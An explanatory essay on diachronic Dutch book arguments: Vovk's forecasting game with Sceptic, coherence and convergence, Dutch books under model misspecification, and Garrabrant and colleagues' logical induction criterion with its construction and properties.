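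If the forecaster learned only whether it rained, he could obtain each forecast by conditioning the previous one on the day's weather. Real forecasters also receive data from weather stations around the world, and nobody could list in advance everything these data might show. Vovk adds that a forecaster with limited computing power may change his forecasts by continuing to process the data he already has.

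By Vovk's result, for any sequence of outcomes and any sequence of such forecasts, there is a probability model in which outside information arrives each day. In this model, there is a positive probability that those outcomes occur and the forecaster arrives at each of those forecasts by conditioning on everything he has learned so far.

A single revision shows how the proof works. On Monday morning, the forecaster gives rain on Tuesday a probability of 0.2 if Monday is dry. Monday is dry, but on Tuesday morning he announces 0.8. Suppose that after a dry Monday there was a 1/10 chance of a storm warning overnight, and that rain had probability 0.8 with a warning and 2/15 without one. The average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 2/15 = 0.2, which matches Monday's forecast. A forecaster who received the warning and conditioned on it would announce 0.8. The chance of a warning could be any positive number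 below 1/4, with the probability of rain without a warning adjusted to keep the average at 0.2. Vovk inserts a possible piece of news like this after each day in turn.

It follows that no bettor can make what Vovk calls a gratis gain, which is a profit in the actual course of events from a betting strategy that could not have lost money in any other course. In the model, every trade at the forecaster's prices has an expected gain of zero, so any strategy made up of such trades does too. A strategy that never lost money and made some with positive probability would have a positive expected gain, so no such strategy exists, whether or not the forecaster follows a rule.

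This is consistent with the Lewis–Teller result, because the bookie there knows the agent's updating rule. In the forecast example, he knows that the agent will price rain at 0.6 instead of 0.8 after a rain forecast. He therefore needs to make a profit only at 0.6, whereas Vovk's bettor must avoid a loss at every price the forecaster might announce. Outside information could explain the 0.6 only if other news might have pushed the price above 0.8, so that the possible prices averaged 0.8. The agent's commitment to 0.6 rules this out.

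So a bettor can sometimes exploit a rule that he knows in advance, but nobody can ever prove from a record of past forecasts alone that he could have made a sure gain. This is a weak defense of the forecaster, because it can be very improbable that he was conditioning on new evidence. Someone who announces 0.2 and 0.8 on alternate mornings for a year could have been conditioning all along, but only if every night he received evidence that had at most a 1/4 chance of arriving.

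### Growing rich from a capital of 1

Vovk's replacement for sure loss takes account of how improbable such an explanation is. He adds a player called Sceptic, who bets against the forecaster, starting with a capital of 1. Sceptic can buy or sell any number of tickets at the forecaster's prices, but if his capital ever falls below zero, he loses the game. For a single ticket with price *p*_*n* on day *n*, of which Sceptic then holds *f*_*n*, his capital K changes by the rule

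K_*n*+1 = K_*n* + *f*_*n* × (*p*_*n*+1 − *p*_*n*).

He must choose *f*_*n* before he sees the next price. A negative *f*_*n* means he has sold tickets and profits if the price falls. The full version has a separate ticket for every possible sequence of future weather.

If Sceptic grows rich, he has discredited the forecaster. Vovk calls such a profit "almost gratis" because Sceptic risked only his initial capital, which might be a single cent.

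Suppose the price of a ticket swings between 0.2 and 0.8, and Sceptic spends all his money on tickets when the price is low and sells them all when it is high.

| Price | Sceptic's trade | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Buys 5 tickets | 1 |
| 0.8 | Sells 5 tickets | 4 |
| 0.2 | Buys 20 tickets | 4 |
| 0.8 | Sells 20 tickets | 16 |
| 0.2 | Buys 80 tickets | 16 |
| 0.8 | Sells 80 tickets | 64 |

Each cycle multiplies his capital by 4. But if the price had never recovered from one of its falls and the proposition had turned out false, he would have lost everything, including his earlier winnings. If he spends only half his capital each time, he multiplies it by 2.5 per cycle and has about 15.6 after three, but he would keep half his capital if the price failed to recover.

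Sceptic makes this profit without anyone learning whether the proposition is true. This matters to a radical probabilist, who may doubt that we ever become certain of anything. Skyrms points out that even the ordinary Dutch book argument for additivity assumes a day on which people learn the truth and settle their bets. Vovk compares bets with and without such a day to futures contracts, which have a settlement date, and stocks, whose prices can go on changing forever. A trader can still profit from a stock by selling it for more than they paid.

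If the forecasts come from conditioning in some probability model, then in that model Sceptic's expected capital is always 1, whatever his strategy. Since his capital is never negative, the probability that it ends at 64 or more is at most 1/64. A final capital of 64 therefore means that either the forecaster was not conditioning on his evidence with the right probabilities, or something happened that had at most a 1/64 chance. Vovk uses this idea to define the upper probability of an event as, roughly, the smallest starting capital that Sceptic can turn into at least 1 whenever the event happens.

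Sceptic can also bet on the falls. When the ticket costs 0.8, he can buy a ticket on the opposite proposition for 0.2, and it will be worth 0.8 after the next fall. By trading both tickets he multiplies his capital by 4 at every swing, so three rises with two falls between them bring it to 1,024. This matches the respectable explanation of the same prices, which requires five surprises in a row, each with at most a 1/4 chance, and so has a probability of at most 1/1,024.

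The strategy has to be fixed before anyone sees the prices. For any record of changing prices, we can find a strategy that would have made a large profit, so finding one afterwards proves nothing. Even a strategy chosen in advance will sometimes discredit a good forecaster. If Sceptic bets against 640 people who all condition correctly, his capital may reach 64 against an average of up to ten of them.

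Vovk also shows why it matters whether a forecaster passes. Suppose someone makes N decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next K observations, and always chooses the option with the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts. For any small number ε, either her total loss exceeds that of any given rival by less than 2√(KN ln(1/ε)), or Sceptic has a strategy that turns 1 into at least 1/ε. If she makes 1,000 decisions that each depend on one day's weather, and ε is 0.01, the bound is about 136, or 0.14 per decision. So unless Sceptic can multiply his money by 100, trusting the forecasts has not left her much worse off than her rival. The guarantee is useless if K is close to N. If all 1,000 decisions depend on the weather on the last day, one reasonable but unlucky forecast can make every decision wrong.

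### A perfect conditioner and a fair coin

Sceptic can profit by betting on the observations or by betting that the forecaster's next forecast will differ from the conditional probabilities implied by the last one. If the forecaster updates by conditioning, Sceptic can profit only from bets on the observations, but these can be enough to make his profits grow without limit.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with chance 1/3 and that it lands heads with chance 2/3, and gives each a credence of 1/2. In fact, the coin is fair. Each heads doubles the odds in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis, and each tails halves them. If *d* is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the agent's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis is therefore 2^*d* / (1 + 2^*d*).

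| Heads minus tails | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the 2/3 hypothesis | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Since the coin is fair, *d* is equally likely to go up or down by 1 at each toss. Starting from +1, it reaches a large number M before −1 with probability 2/(M + 1). This probability shrinks to zero as M grows, so *d* will eventually fall to −1 with probability 1. By the same reasoning, it will then climb back to +1, and so on. The agent's credence therefore crosses back and forth between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

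A trader can buy a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis whenever its price is 1/3 of a dollar and sell it when the price reaches 2/3, gaining 1/3 per cycle. He never owns more than one ticket, so he never risks more than the 1/3 he paid for the first one, and there is no limit to what he can win. His winnings grow slowly, because the number of cycles increases only with the square root of the number of tosses, averaging about 6 in the first thousand tosses and 200 in the first million.

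A bookie would make money faster by betting on the tosses themselves. The agent is nearly convinced of one hypothesis or the other most of the time, so it usually prices heads close to 1/3 or 2/3. If the bookie bought a $1 heads ticket whenever the price was below 1/2 and sold one whenever it was above, he would make about $150 on average in the first thousand tosses. But he would lose on many of the tosses, and a bad run could cost him much more than a third of a dollar.

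The agent regards each of the trader's purchases and sales as fair. When its credence in the 2/3 hypothesis is 1/3, its credence that the next toss will land heads is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. Heads would raise the price of the ticket to 1/2, and tails would lower it to 1/5. The expected price after the toss is 4/9 × 1/2 + 5/9 × 1/5 = 1/3, which is what the trader pays.

The agent can also work out the chance that the price will ever reach 2/3. If the 2/3 hypothesis is true, the price is certain to get there, and if the 1/3 hypothesis is true, the chance is 1/4. Weighting these by the agent's credences gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. If the price never gets there, the agent expects the ticket to become worthless. It therefore thinks the trader is equally likely to win or lose a third of a dollar. There is also no Dutch strategy against the agent, since a long enough run of tails would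 leave the trader with a nearly worthless ticket.

When its credence is 1/3, the agent gives ten more rises to 2/3 a chance of only 1 in 524,288. If those rises happen and its credence then falls back to 1/3, it will still give the trader an even chance of winning the next time. Its credences depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, so it learns nothing from how often its credence has moved between 1/3 and 2/3.

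### Expecting to settle down

Every agent that satisfies Reflection must be certain that its price for a ticket won't swing back and forth between two fixed levels forever. Suppose a trader buys one ticket whenever the price falls to *a* or below and sells it when the price reaches *b* or above. He gains at least *b* − *a* per cycle and loses at most *a* on a ticket he never sells. The agent considers every trade fair, so it expects him to gain nothing overall. Its expected number of cycles is therefore at most *a*/(*b* − *a*). This bound is 1 for prices of 1/3 and 2/3, and 1/3 for prices of 0.2 and 0.8.

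An agent whose expected number of cycles is finite must assign probability zero to there being infinitely many cycles. Since this holds for every pair of prices, the agent should be certain that its credence will eventually converge. As Skyrms puts it, "coherence entails convergence". The usual proof relies on countable additivity, which the agent needs to combine its certainties about infinitely many pairs of prices. De Finetti rejected that axiom, but Skyrms reports that Zabell, in *It All Adds Up* (2002), recovered a version of the result that allows only finitely many bets at each time.

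Both versions describe what a coherent agent expects, and that expectation may be wrong. The agent with two hypotheses is certain that its credence will converge, but the credence never does. The logical induction criterion gives a stronger guarantee, that the credences actually converge.

### Irrational or only mistaken?

One can defend this agent by saying that its only error was to rule out a fair coin at the start. On this view, it is no more irrational than the agent that priced a fair coin at 1/3 for heads. It responded correctly to every toss, and by its own credences the trader was extraordinarily lucky. Giving the fair coin an initial credence of just 1% would have prevented its losses. That credence would have risen to about 50% after 78 tosses if half of them landed heads. In the long run the agent would have become nearly certain that the coin was fair, and the trader's ticket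 would have become almost worthless.

But the trader doesn't need to know that the coin is fair. He uses only the agent's prices, which the agent can also see. The agent accepts every trade, the trader can repeat the trick forever, and the agent could have avoided the loss by keeping its price constant. Of the five features that made the coin bettor and Mr. S. look foolish, only the certainty of the loss is missing.

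Never ruling out the truth is also a demanding requirement, because the real world is too big for any agent inside it to describe completely. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions, since each would choose the move that beats the other's.

Adding more hypotheses helps only up to a point. An agent that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely would cope well with a fair coin. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The proportion of heads will keep swinging between about 1/6 and 5/6, and the agent's credence that the coin favors heads will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. We could add a hypothesis for this pattern, but there would always be other patterns that the agent's hypotheses don't cover.

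If the agent plans to ignore the tosses to stop the trader, it exposes itself to a sure loss. Its present credence in the 2/3 hypothesis, given that the first toss lands heads, is 2/3. If it announces that it will stay at 1/2 anyway, a bookie can use the Lewis–Teller strategy to take (2/3 − 1/2) × 1/2 of a dollar from it, or about 8 cents, however the coin lands. The agent could instead notice after several cycles that something is wrong and change its mind without having planned to, which radical probabilism permits.

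"Only mistaken" seems a fair description of the agent after a few tosses, but it is less convincing after ten cycles. By then, the agent has seen something it considered nearly impossible, and a sensible person would begin to doubt both hypotheses.

### Certain loss and expected loss

An agent can also consider all the right possibilities but misjudge how likely each would make the evidence. Economists call such an agent's model misspecified. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, show that whether a bookie can exploit it depends on whether the loss must be certain or only expected. In their setting, the agent bets on which of several states is true, and each state gives every possible piece of evidence an objective probability. They distinguish two kinds of book:

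- In a deterministic Dutch book, the agent's total winnings are never positive, whatever the state and the evidence, and are negative in at least one case.
- In a Dutch book in their broader sense, the agent's expected winnings are not positive in any state and are negative in at least one. The expectation uses the true probabilities of the evidence, not the agent's.

In their example, Larry wants to see the New Year's fireworks, which will be at the square, the marina or the park. He takes the first bus that comes, which is equally likely to go to any of the three. If he arrives at the wrong place, he regrets not leaving home earlier and becomes 75% confident that the previous bus would have taken him to the fireworks. The bookie then offers him a bet that pays him $9 if he is right and costs him $10 if he is wrong. By his own credences, he expects to gain $4.25.

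| | Bus goes to the square | Bus goes to the marina | Bus goes to the park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks at the square | no bet | +9 | −10 | −1/3 |
| Fireworks at the marina | −10 | no bet | +9 | −1/3 |
| Fireworks at the park | +9 | −10 | no bet | −1/3 |

Larry loses a third of a dollar on average wherever the fireworks are, so the bookie doesn't need to know their location. Larry may win $9 on any given night. The loss becomes reliable only if the bookie makes the same offers to many people who bet as Larry does, or to Larry himself year after year.

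Catonini and Lanzani prove that an agent is safe from deterministic Dutch books exactly when each of its credences is a weighted average of the credences it might have next. This is equivalent to updating by Bayes' rule with some set of probabilities for the evidence, even if those probabilities are wrong. Misjudging the evidence therefore doesn't expose an agent to a sure loss, unless it still believes in a state that the evidence has ruled out.

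Avoiding expected losses is harder. The agent must update from a single set of initial credences, using the correct probabilities for the evidence in each state. If it gives some states an initial credence of zero, it also needs a backup set of credences to use if the evidence rules out every state with positive credence. The initial credences can be anything, because no state has an objective probability in this setting. The bookie doesn't need perfect knowledge of the probabilities if the agent's errors are large enough compared with his own.

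Suppose, for example, that an agent has a coin from one of two mints, and its credence in each mint is 1/2. It believes that coins from mint A land heads with chance 1/3 and coins from mint B with chance 2/3, but in fact both mints make fair coins. After one toss, its credence in mint B is 2/3 if the coin landed heads and 1/3 if it landed tails. The bookie sells it a $1 ticket on mint B for 65 cents after heads, and buys one from it for 35 cents after tails. If the coin came from mint B, the agent gains 35 cents after heads and loses 65 cents after tails. If the coin came from mint A, these results are reversed. Since the coin is fair, the agent loses 15 cents on average, whichever mint the coin came from.

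The agent with two hypotheses made a different mistake. It was right about how each of its two possible coins would behave, but gave no credence to the coin being fair. If the chance of heads had been 1/3, the trader who bought tickets on the 2/3 hypothesis would have lost money on average. His strategy is therefore not a Dutch book even in the broader sense, and Catonini and Lanzani's theorem implies that no Dutch book exists against this agent. But the coin is in fact fair, and the trader's winnings grow without limit.

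## Unlimited gain on a limited budget: the logical induction criterion

The trader who profited from the agent with two hypotheses was never certain to win, but he risked no more than a third of a dollar, and his winnings had no limit. Logical induction defines exploitation as this combination of limited risk and unlimited winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted the definition because no reasoner can pass the classical test when its beliefs are about mathematics.

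### Losing to anyone with a proof

Suppose an agent has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, and sets a price of 10 cents for a ticket that pays out if the digit is a 7. A bookie who knows the digit buys the ticket if it is a 7 and sells the ticket if it isn't. His profit is certain, because the digit could not have been different. The agent's price is also incoherent if the probability axioms cover mathematical truths. A coherent agent can't be less sure of a conclusion than of something that implies it, and the value of the digit follows from the same arithmetic as 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

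To be safe from every such bookie, an agent would need to be certain of every provable statement. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. No computer program can achieve it, because no program can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit two philosophers with asking for a weaker test. In 1967 Ian Hacking discussed ways to relax both coherence and the Dutch book requirement. One way is to apply the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. In 1990 Ellery Eells pointed out flaws in Hacking's solution, but agreed that de Finetti's standard was implausibly strong, because a bookie can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Both hoped that agents who were nearly impossible to exploit would reason well. However, a rule that waits for proof doesn't yet apply to a mathematician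 who strongly suspects that A implies B, even though she already has some reason to price B at least as high as A.

It is also hard to apply the rule that the bookie must know nothing the agent doesn't. If someone shows you a long row of ones with plus signs between them, you know how to find out whether the sum is even, but you would have to count, so it is unclear whether you already know the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this question by taking the agent's beliefs to be the prices it writes down each day and limiting the bookie's computing time rather than his knowledge.

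### The definition

A deductive process is a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the set D_*n* for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. On day *n*, the agent posts a price P_*n*(A) between 0 and 1 for a $1 ticket on each sentence A. A program must be able to compute these prices, but there is no limit on how long it can take.

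A trader is a strategy that places orders every day for finitely many kinds of ticket. Each order is a formula that gives the number of tickets to buy as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means a sale. For example, a trader might buy P_*n*(not-not-A) − P_*n*(A) tickets on A and sell the same number on "not-not-A". It would then be buying the cheaper of two equivalent tickets and selling the more expensive one, regardless of how likely A is. The trader must write its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, that is, within a number of steps given by a fixed polynomial, such as *n*² or 5*n*³.

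A plausible world on day *n* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that makes everything in D_*n* true and respects "and", "or" and "not". It need not respect arithmetic, so there is a plausible world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 until the deductive process releases something that rules it out. Allowing such worlds keeps plausibility easy to check for any finite list of sentences. Checking a world for hidden mathematical contradictions would require the omniscience that the definition is meant to avoid.

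Let T_*i*(A) be the number of tickets on A that the trader bought on day *i*, and let W(A) be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The value in W of everything the trader has done by day *n* is

V_*n*(W) = the sum, over all days *i* up to *n* and all sentences A, of T_*i*(A) × (W(A) − P_*i*(A)).

The trader exploits the prices if the set of such values, over every day *n* and every world W plausible on that day, is bounded below but not above. Its losses in plausible worlds never exceed some fixed amount, but for any amount, there is a day and a plausible world in which its winnings are larger. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that satisfies this criterion.

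Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one ticket every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10.

| | Day 1 | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in a plausible world | −0.50 | −4.50 | +5 | +50 |
| Highest value in a plausible world | +0.50 | +4.50 | +5 | +50 |

The trader never stands to lose more than $4.50, and its winnings grow by 50 cents a day, so it exploits the prices.

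A trader can profit even if none of its tickets ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader that buys 10 tickets on A at 20 cents and 10 on B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process has released "A or B", in every plausible world at least one set of tickets is worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this every day.

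### What each clause prevents

The lower bound works like a margin requirement. A fixed deposit must cover the trader's worst-case loss, judged only by what the deductive process has released so far. Without this clause, a trader could beat even good prices by doubling its stakes after each loss.

Suppose an agent charges 50 cents for tickets on whether various digits of π are even, where the digits are so remote that nobody can compute them in time. A trader buys one ticket. After each loss it buys twice as many tickets on the next digit, and after a win it goes back to one. Three losses cost it 50 cents, $1 and $2, or $3.50, and a win on the next eight tickets earns $4. Every run of bets therefore ends with the trader 50 cents further ahead, though the agent has made no mistake. But ten losses in a row put the trader $511.50 down. If the digits behave like coin tosses, it will keep having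 losing runs long enough to wipe out all its earlier winnings plus any given sum. The trader's possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the prices. Vovk's Sceptic faces a similar restriction on losses.

The definition also requires the winnings to be unlimited, so an agent can lose a finite amount to each trader before it corrects its error and still not count as exploitable. If a single profit at limited risk were enough, any trader with one proof that the agent lacked could exploit it.

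The criterion requires continuity because some sentences are about the prices themselves. Using a technique of Gödel's, one can write a sentence for each day *n* that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy a ticket on this sentence whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one whenever it is 50 cents or more. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is false and the trader gains 50 cents. By waiting for each ticket to settle before trading again, the trader would never have more than 50 cents at stake, and no computable prices could keep its gains from growing without limit.

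A continuous trader can't jump from buying to selling. If it buys a ticket at 49 cents and sells one at 51, it must do neither at some price in between, and the agent can post that price. In effect, traders see prices only to a finite precision. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents as *n* grows, and get so close that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing whether they will be above or below 50 cents.

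With unlimited computing time, a trader could get around the continuity rule by running the agent's own program to find out today's price in advance, then placing an unconditional order to buy or sell. Such an order is continuous because it doesn't depend on the prices. Every computable sequence of prices would again fail. For the same reason, a logical inductor for arithmetic can't compute its own prices in polynomial time, because then a polynomial-time trader could compute them too.

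### Which bookies count

The classical arguments about bets over time allow the bookie to know the agent's updating rule but not what will happen. This distinction does not hold in mathematics. The value of a digit of π, and the price that a known program will post next week for a bet on it, both follow from facts the bookie already has, so whether he knows them depends on how long he can compute.

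Logical induction therefore admits every trader that runs in polynomial time, including traders that cannot be sure of winning. A trader that buys below one price and sells above a higher one doesn't need to predict that the price will recover, because the class contains such a trader for every pair of price levels. Most of these traders may gain nothing, but if a price swung forever, at least one would have the right levels and would gain without limit. The criterion forbids this for every trader in the class, so the price must settle.

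Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time as the limit on traders largely for mathematical convenience. With a stricter limit, such as a multiple of *n*² steps, the agent could compute its prices faster but would not have to notice as many patterns. A looser limit makes the criterion harder to meet, because the agent's prices must be safe from additional traders as well as those already allowed.

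But a logical inductor already meets the criterion under some looser limits on traders' running time if we look at its prices less often. Take its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the *n*th date is 2^(2^*n*), and treat them as the prices for days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on of a new sequence. Take the releases of the deductive process on the same dates. No trader that runs in exponential time can exploit the new sequence. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original prices by making the same trades on those dates only. It would have enough time because the dates grow so fast that a fixed power of the date soon exceeds the number of steps the exponential-time trader needs. Between the dates, its holdings stay the same and the set of plausible worlds can only shrink, so its possible losses don't grow.

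The reverse is false, because prices that are safe on these dates could be absurd on all the others and might never converge. Much of the difference between the two classes is therefore in how soon the agent has to learn.

### Building prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. They start with the easier task of protecting the agent against a single trader whose orders it can see.

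Suppose the trader buys 0.3 − *p* tickets on A when the price is *p*, which means it sells when the price is above 0.3. If the agent posts 0.3, the trader doesn't trade. If the trader would instead buy at every price, the agent can post $1, since nobody can profit by paying $1 for a ticket that pays at most $1. If the trader would sell at every price, the agent can post $0.

With several sentences, the trader's order for one ticket may depend on the prices of the others. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any list of prices by raising or lowering each one by the number of tickets the trader would buy or sell at those prices, stopping at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, and it maps the cube of possible price lists into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one list unchanged. At the prices on that list, the trader buys only tickets that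 cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which the agent can't write down. The agent therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list at which the trader would gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n* in any world. The trader's gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

The agent has to resist infinitely many traders, so the construction merges them into one. It first gives each trader a budget, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. A trader must stop if its past trades have used up its budget in any plausible world. Otherwise, the construction scales down its orders as needed so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. For example, a trader with a budget of $1 that is 60 cents down in some plausible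 world has 40 cents left there. If its next trade could lose 80 cents in that world, it may make only half the trade. The budget doesn't affect a trader whose losses would have stayed below the limit anyway.

The construction lists all the polynomial-time traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stopping each program after the number of steps the polynomial allows. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. The combined trader contains a copy of trader *k* for every budget of *b* = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, with its orders multiplied by 2^(−*k*−*b*). Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over every *k* and *b*, which is $2.

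Suppose that trader *k* exploits the prices. Its losses stay below some whole number of dollars *b*, even if it misses the first few days, so a budget of *b* never restricts its copy's trades, and that copy has unlimited winnings. The combined trader receives 2^(−*k*−*b*) times those winnings and loses at most $2 on everything else, so its winnings are also unlimited. Therefore, if any polynomial-time trader exploits the prices, the combined trader does too.

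On day *n*, the agent works out the combined trader's orders and searches for prices at which those orders gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars. The combined trader's total winnings therefore never reach $1, so it doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any of the traders it combines. This algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can carry out but that has influenced practical ones.

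### Every logical inductor is a market

Suppose the combined trader had only two members. The first buys 0.3 − *p* tickets on A and has a weight of 1/2, and the second buys 0.5 − *p* and has a weight of 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel when *p* is 11/30, or about 37 cents, because the first then sells a thirtieth of a ticket and the second buys a thirtieth. The agent's price is a compromise between the two that depends on their weights. A very specialized trader can also affect prices. One that only compares the prices of A and "not-not-A" helps to make them consistent, even if A is about something it cannot investigate.

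Every logical inductor can be described as a market like this, even if it wasn't designed as one. Given any sequence of prices, we can assign every polynomial-time trader a weight and a range of budgets, as before, and then add a trader whose orders are always the exact opposite of the others' combined orders at those prices. Supply then equals demand, so a market with these traders could have produced the prices.

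So far this would work for any prices. Only with a logical inductor's prices can the extra trader also keep to a finite budget. Its losses are the other traders' winnings, so it eventually goes broke if one of them exploits the prices. If none does, each budgeted copy can win only a limited amount, and we can choose weights small enough that their combined winnings are limited too. The extra trader can then take the other side of every trade forever without running out of money. Prices therefore satisfy the criterion exactly when they could have come from a market of this kind in which everyone stays within their budget.

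### Convergence and coherence

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. To prove this, suppose that the price of A falls below *p* − ε and rises above *p* + ε infinitely often. A trader that buys low and sells high exploits these prices only if the amount it risks stays bounded. If it bought 10 tickets in the first trough, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, it would profit from every batch, but the amount it risked would grow without limit.

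The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof always holds between zero and one ticket. If *p* is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, it starts buying when the price drops below 0.45 and holds a full ticket whenever the price is below 0.40. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.55 and has sold everything by the time the price is above 0.60. Because it buys and sells gradually, its trades vary continuously with the price.

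Let *t*_*i* be the fraction of a ticket it buys on day *i*, with sales counted as negative, and let P_*i* be the price. After *n* days its cash is

−Σ *t*_*i*P_*i* = Σ *t*_*i*(*p* − P_*i*) − *p* × (tickets held).

It buys only when the price is at least ε/2 below *p* and sells only when the price is at least ε/2 above, so each term *t*_*i*(*p* − P_*i*) is at least ε/2 times the amount traded that day. Since it holds at most one ticket, its cash is at least

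(ε/2) × (total amount traded) − *p*.

Any ticket the trader still holds is worth zero or more, so the total value of its cash and tickets is never below −*p* in any world. Each full swing of the price adds two tickets to the total traded, so if the swings never stop, the trader's cash grows without limit and it exploits the prices. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot swing forever the way the two-hypothesis agent's prices did.

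The limits are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a ticket every day, gaining about 5 cents each time. If A and B exclude each other and the price of "A or B" did not settle at the sum of their prices, a trader could use the three-ticket book from the horse race every day. These are the classical Dutch books, but they now make an agent exploitable only if a trader can keep repeating them. A logical inductor's price for any given theorem approaches the full dollar that logical omniscience would require, but it need not reach a dollar on any particular day.

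If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limit of its price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell toward zero, a trader could buy one ticket at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. The deductive process never rules out the worlds in which the sentence is true, and in those worlds the total value of the trader's tickets would grow without bound. The trader would therefore exploit the prices, even though it would never collect any of this money.

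No program can calculate how long convergence will take. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any ε, a date after which the price must be above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If it is a theorem, we would eventually find the proof. If not, the limit of its price would be below 1, so for some ε we would see a price below 1 − ε after the corresponding date. Either way we would get an answer, which is impossible because no program can decide in general which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

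### Learning ahead of the proofs

A logical inductor has to do more than price theorems correctly in the limit, which an agent could do by pricing every sentence at zero until the deductive process releases it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the only way to prove it for a particular input is to run the program, which takes longer and longer as the inputs get larger. Let the *n*th sentence say that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. A logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the proof will not arrive until long after day *n*.

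If it did not, a trader could buy a ticket on one of these sentences whenever the price was below 1 − ε, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It would never hold more than one unsettled ticket, and it would gain at least ε each time. The same argument works for any series of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them turn out to be right, Hardy can reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

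If no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern in the remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7", before the agent has time to compute the digit, approaches 10 cents as the digits get further out. Otherwise, a trader could profit on average by buying the tickets whenever they were underpriced or selling them whenever they were overpriced.

A logical inductor is also calibrated, in a qualified sense. In an easily generated series of sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, the agent may price infinitely many at about 80 cents on the day they come up. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Otherwise, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often.

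The qualification is necessary because even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain remote digit of π is even and false otherwise. The right price for each is 50 cents. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, nine times as many as all the earlier ones together, so if they are true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. A trader can't exploit this without betting on ever larger clusters before it knows the results, which would put ever larger sums at risk. If a polynomial-time program can find out how each earlier prediction turned out before the agent has to make the next, the average error converges to zero.

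### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor can also post prices for sentences about its own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, as *n* grows, the price on day *n* of the *n*th sentence in an easily generated sequence approaches that day's estimate of the sentence's price on a given later day. If the agent expected the price to rise on average, a trader could buy now and sell later.

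They also prove a version of Reflection. Roughly,

P_now(A | P_later(A) > *p*) is at least about *p*.

Even if an agent now thinks A is unlikely, it would give A a probability above 95% conditional on later being more than 95% confident in A after thinking for longer. Like the other results about series of sentences, this holds only approximately, and the error shrinks as the agent gains experience.

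The exact theorem avoids a paradox by replacing the sharp condition "the later price is above *p*" with one that takes effect gradually as the price passes *p*. Let A be the sentence "A's price on the later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so on that supposition the agent should give A a probability of nearly zero, but a version of Reflection with a sharp condition would require at least 1/2. If the agent supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, on either side, it gives A a probability of about 1/2. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still recognize when trusting them exactly would be a mistake.

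This trust applies to the prices that the agent's program defines, which might differ from the numbers that a computer running the program will display tomorrow. For example, a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation. The theorem doesn't require a logical inductor to trust the result in that case, just as the agent that suspected LSQ in its drink had no reason to trust its later confidence that it could fly.

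## Does the logical induction criterion match the informal idea?

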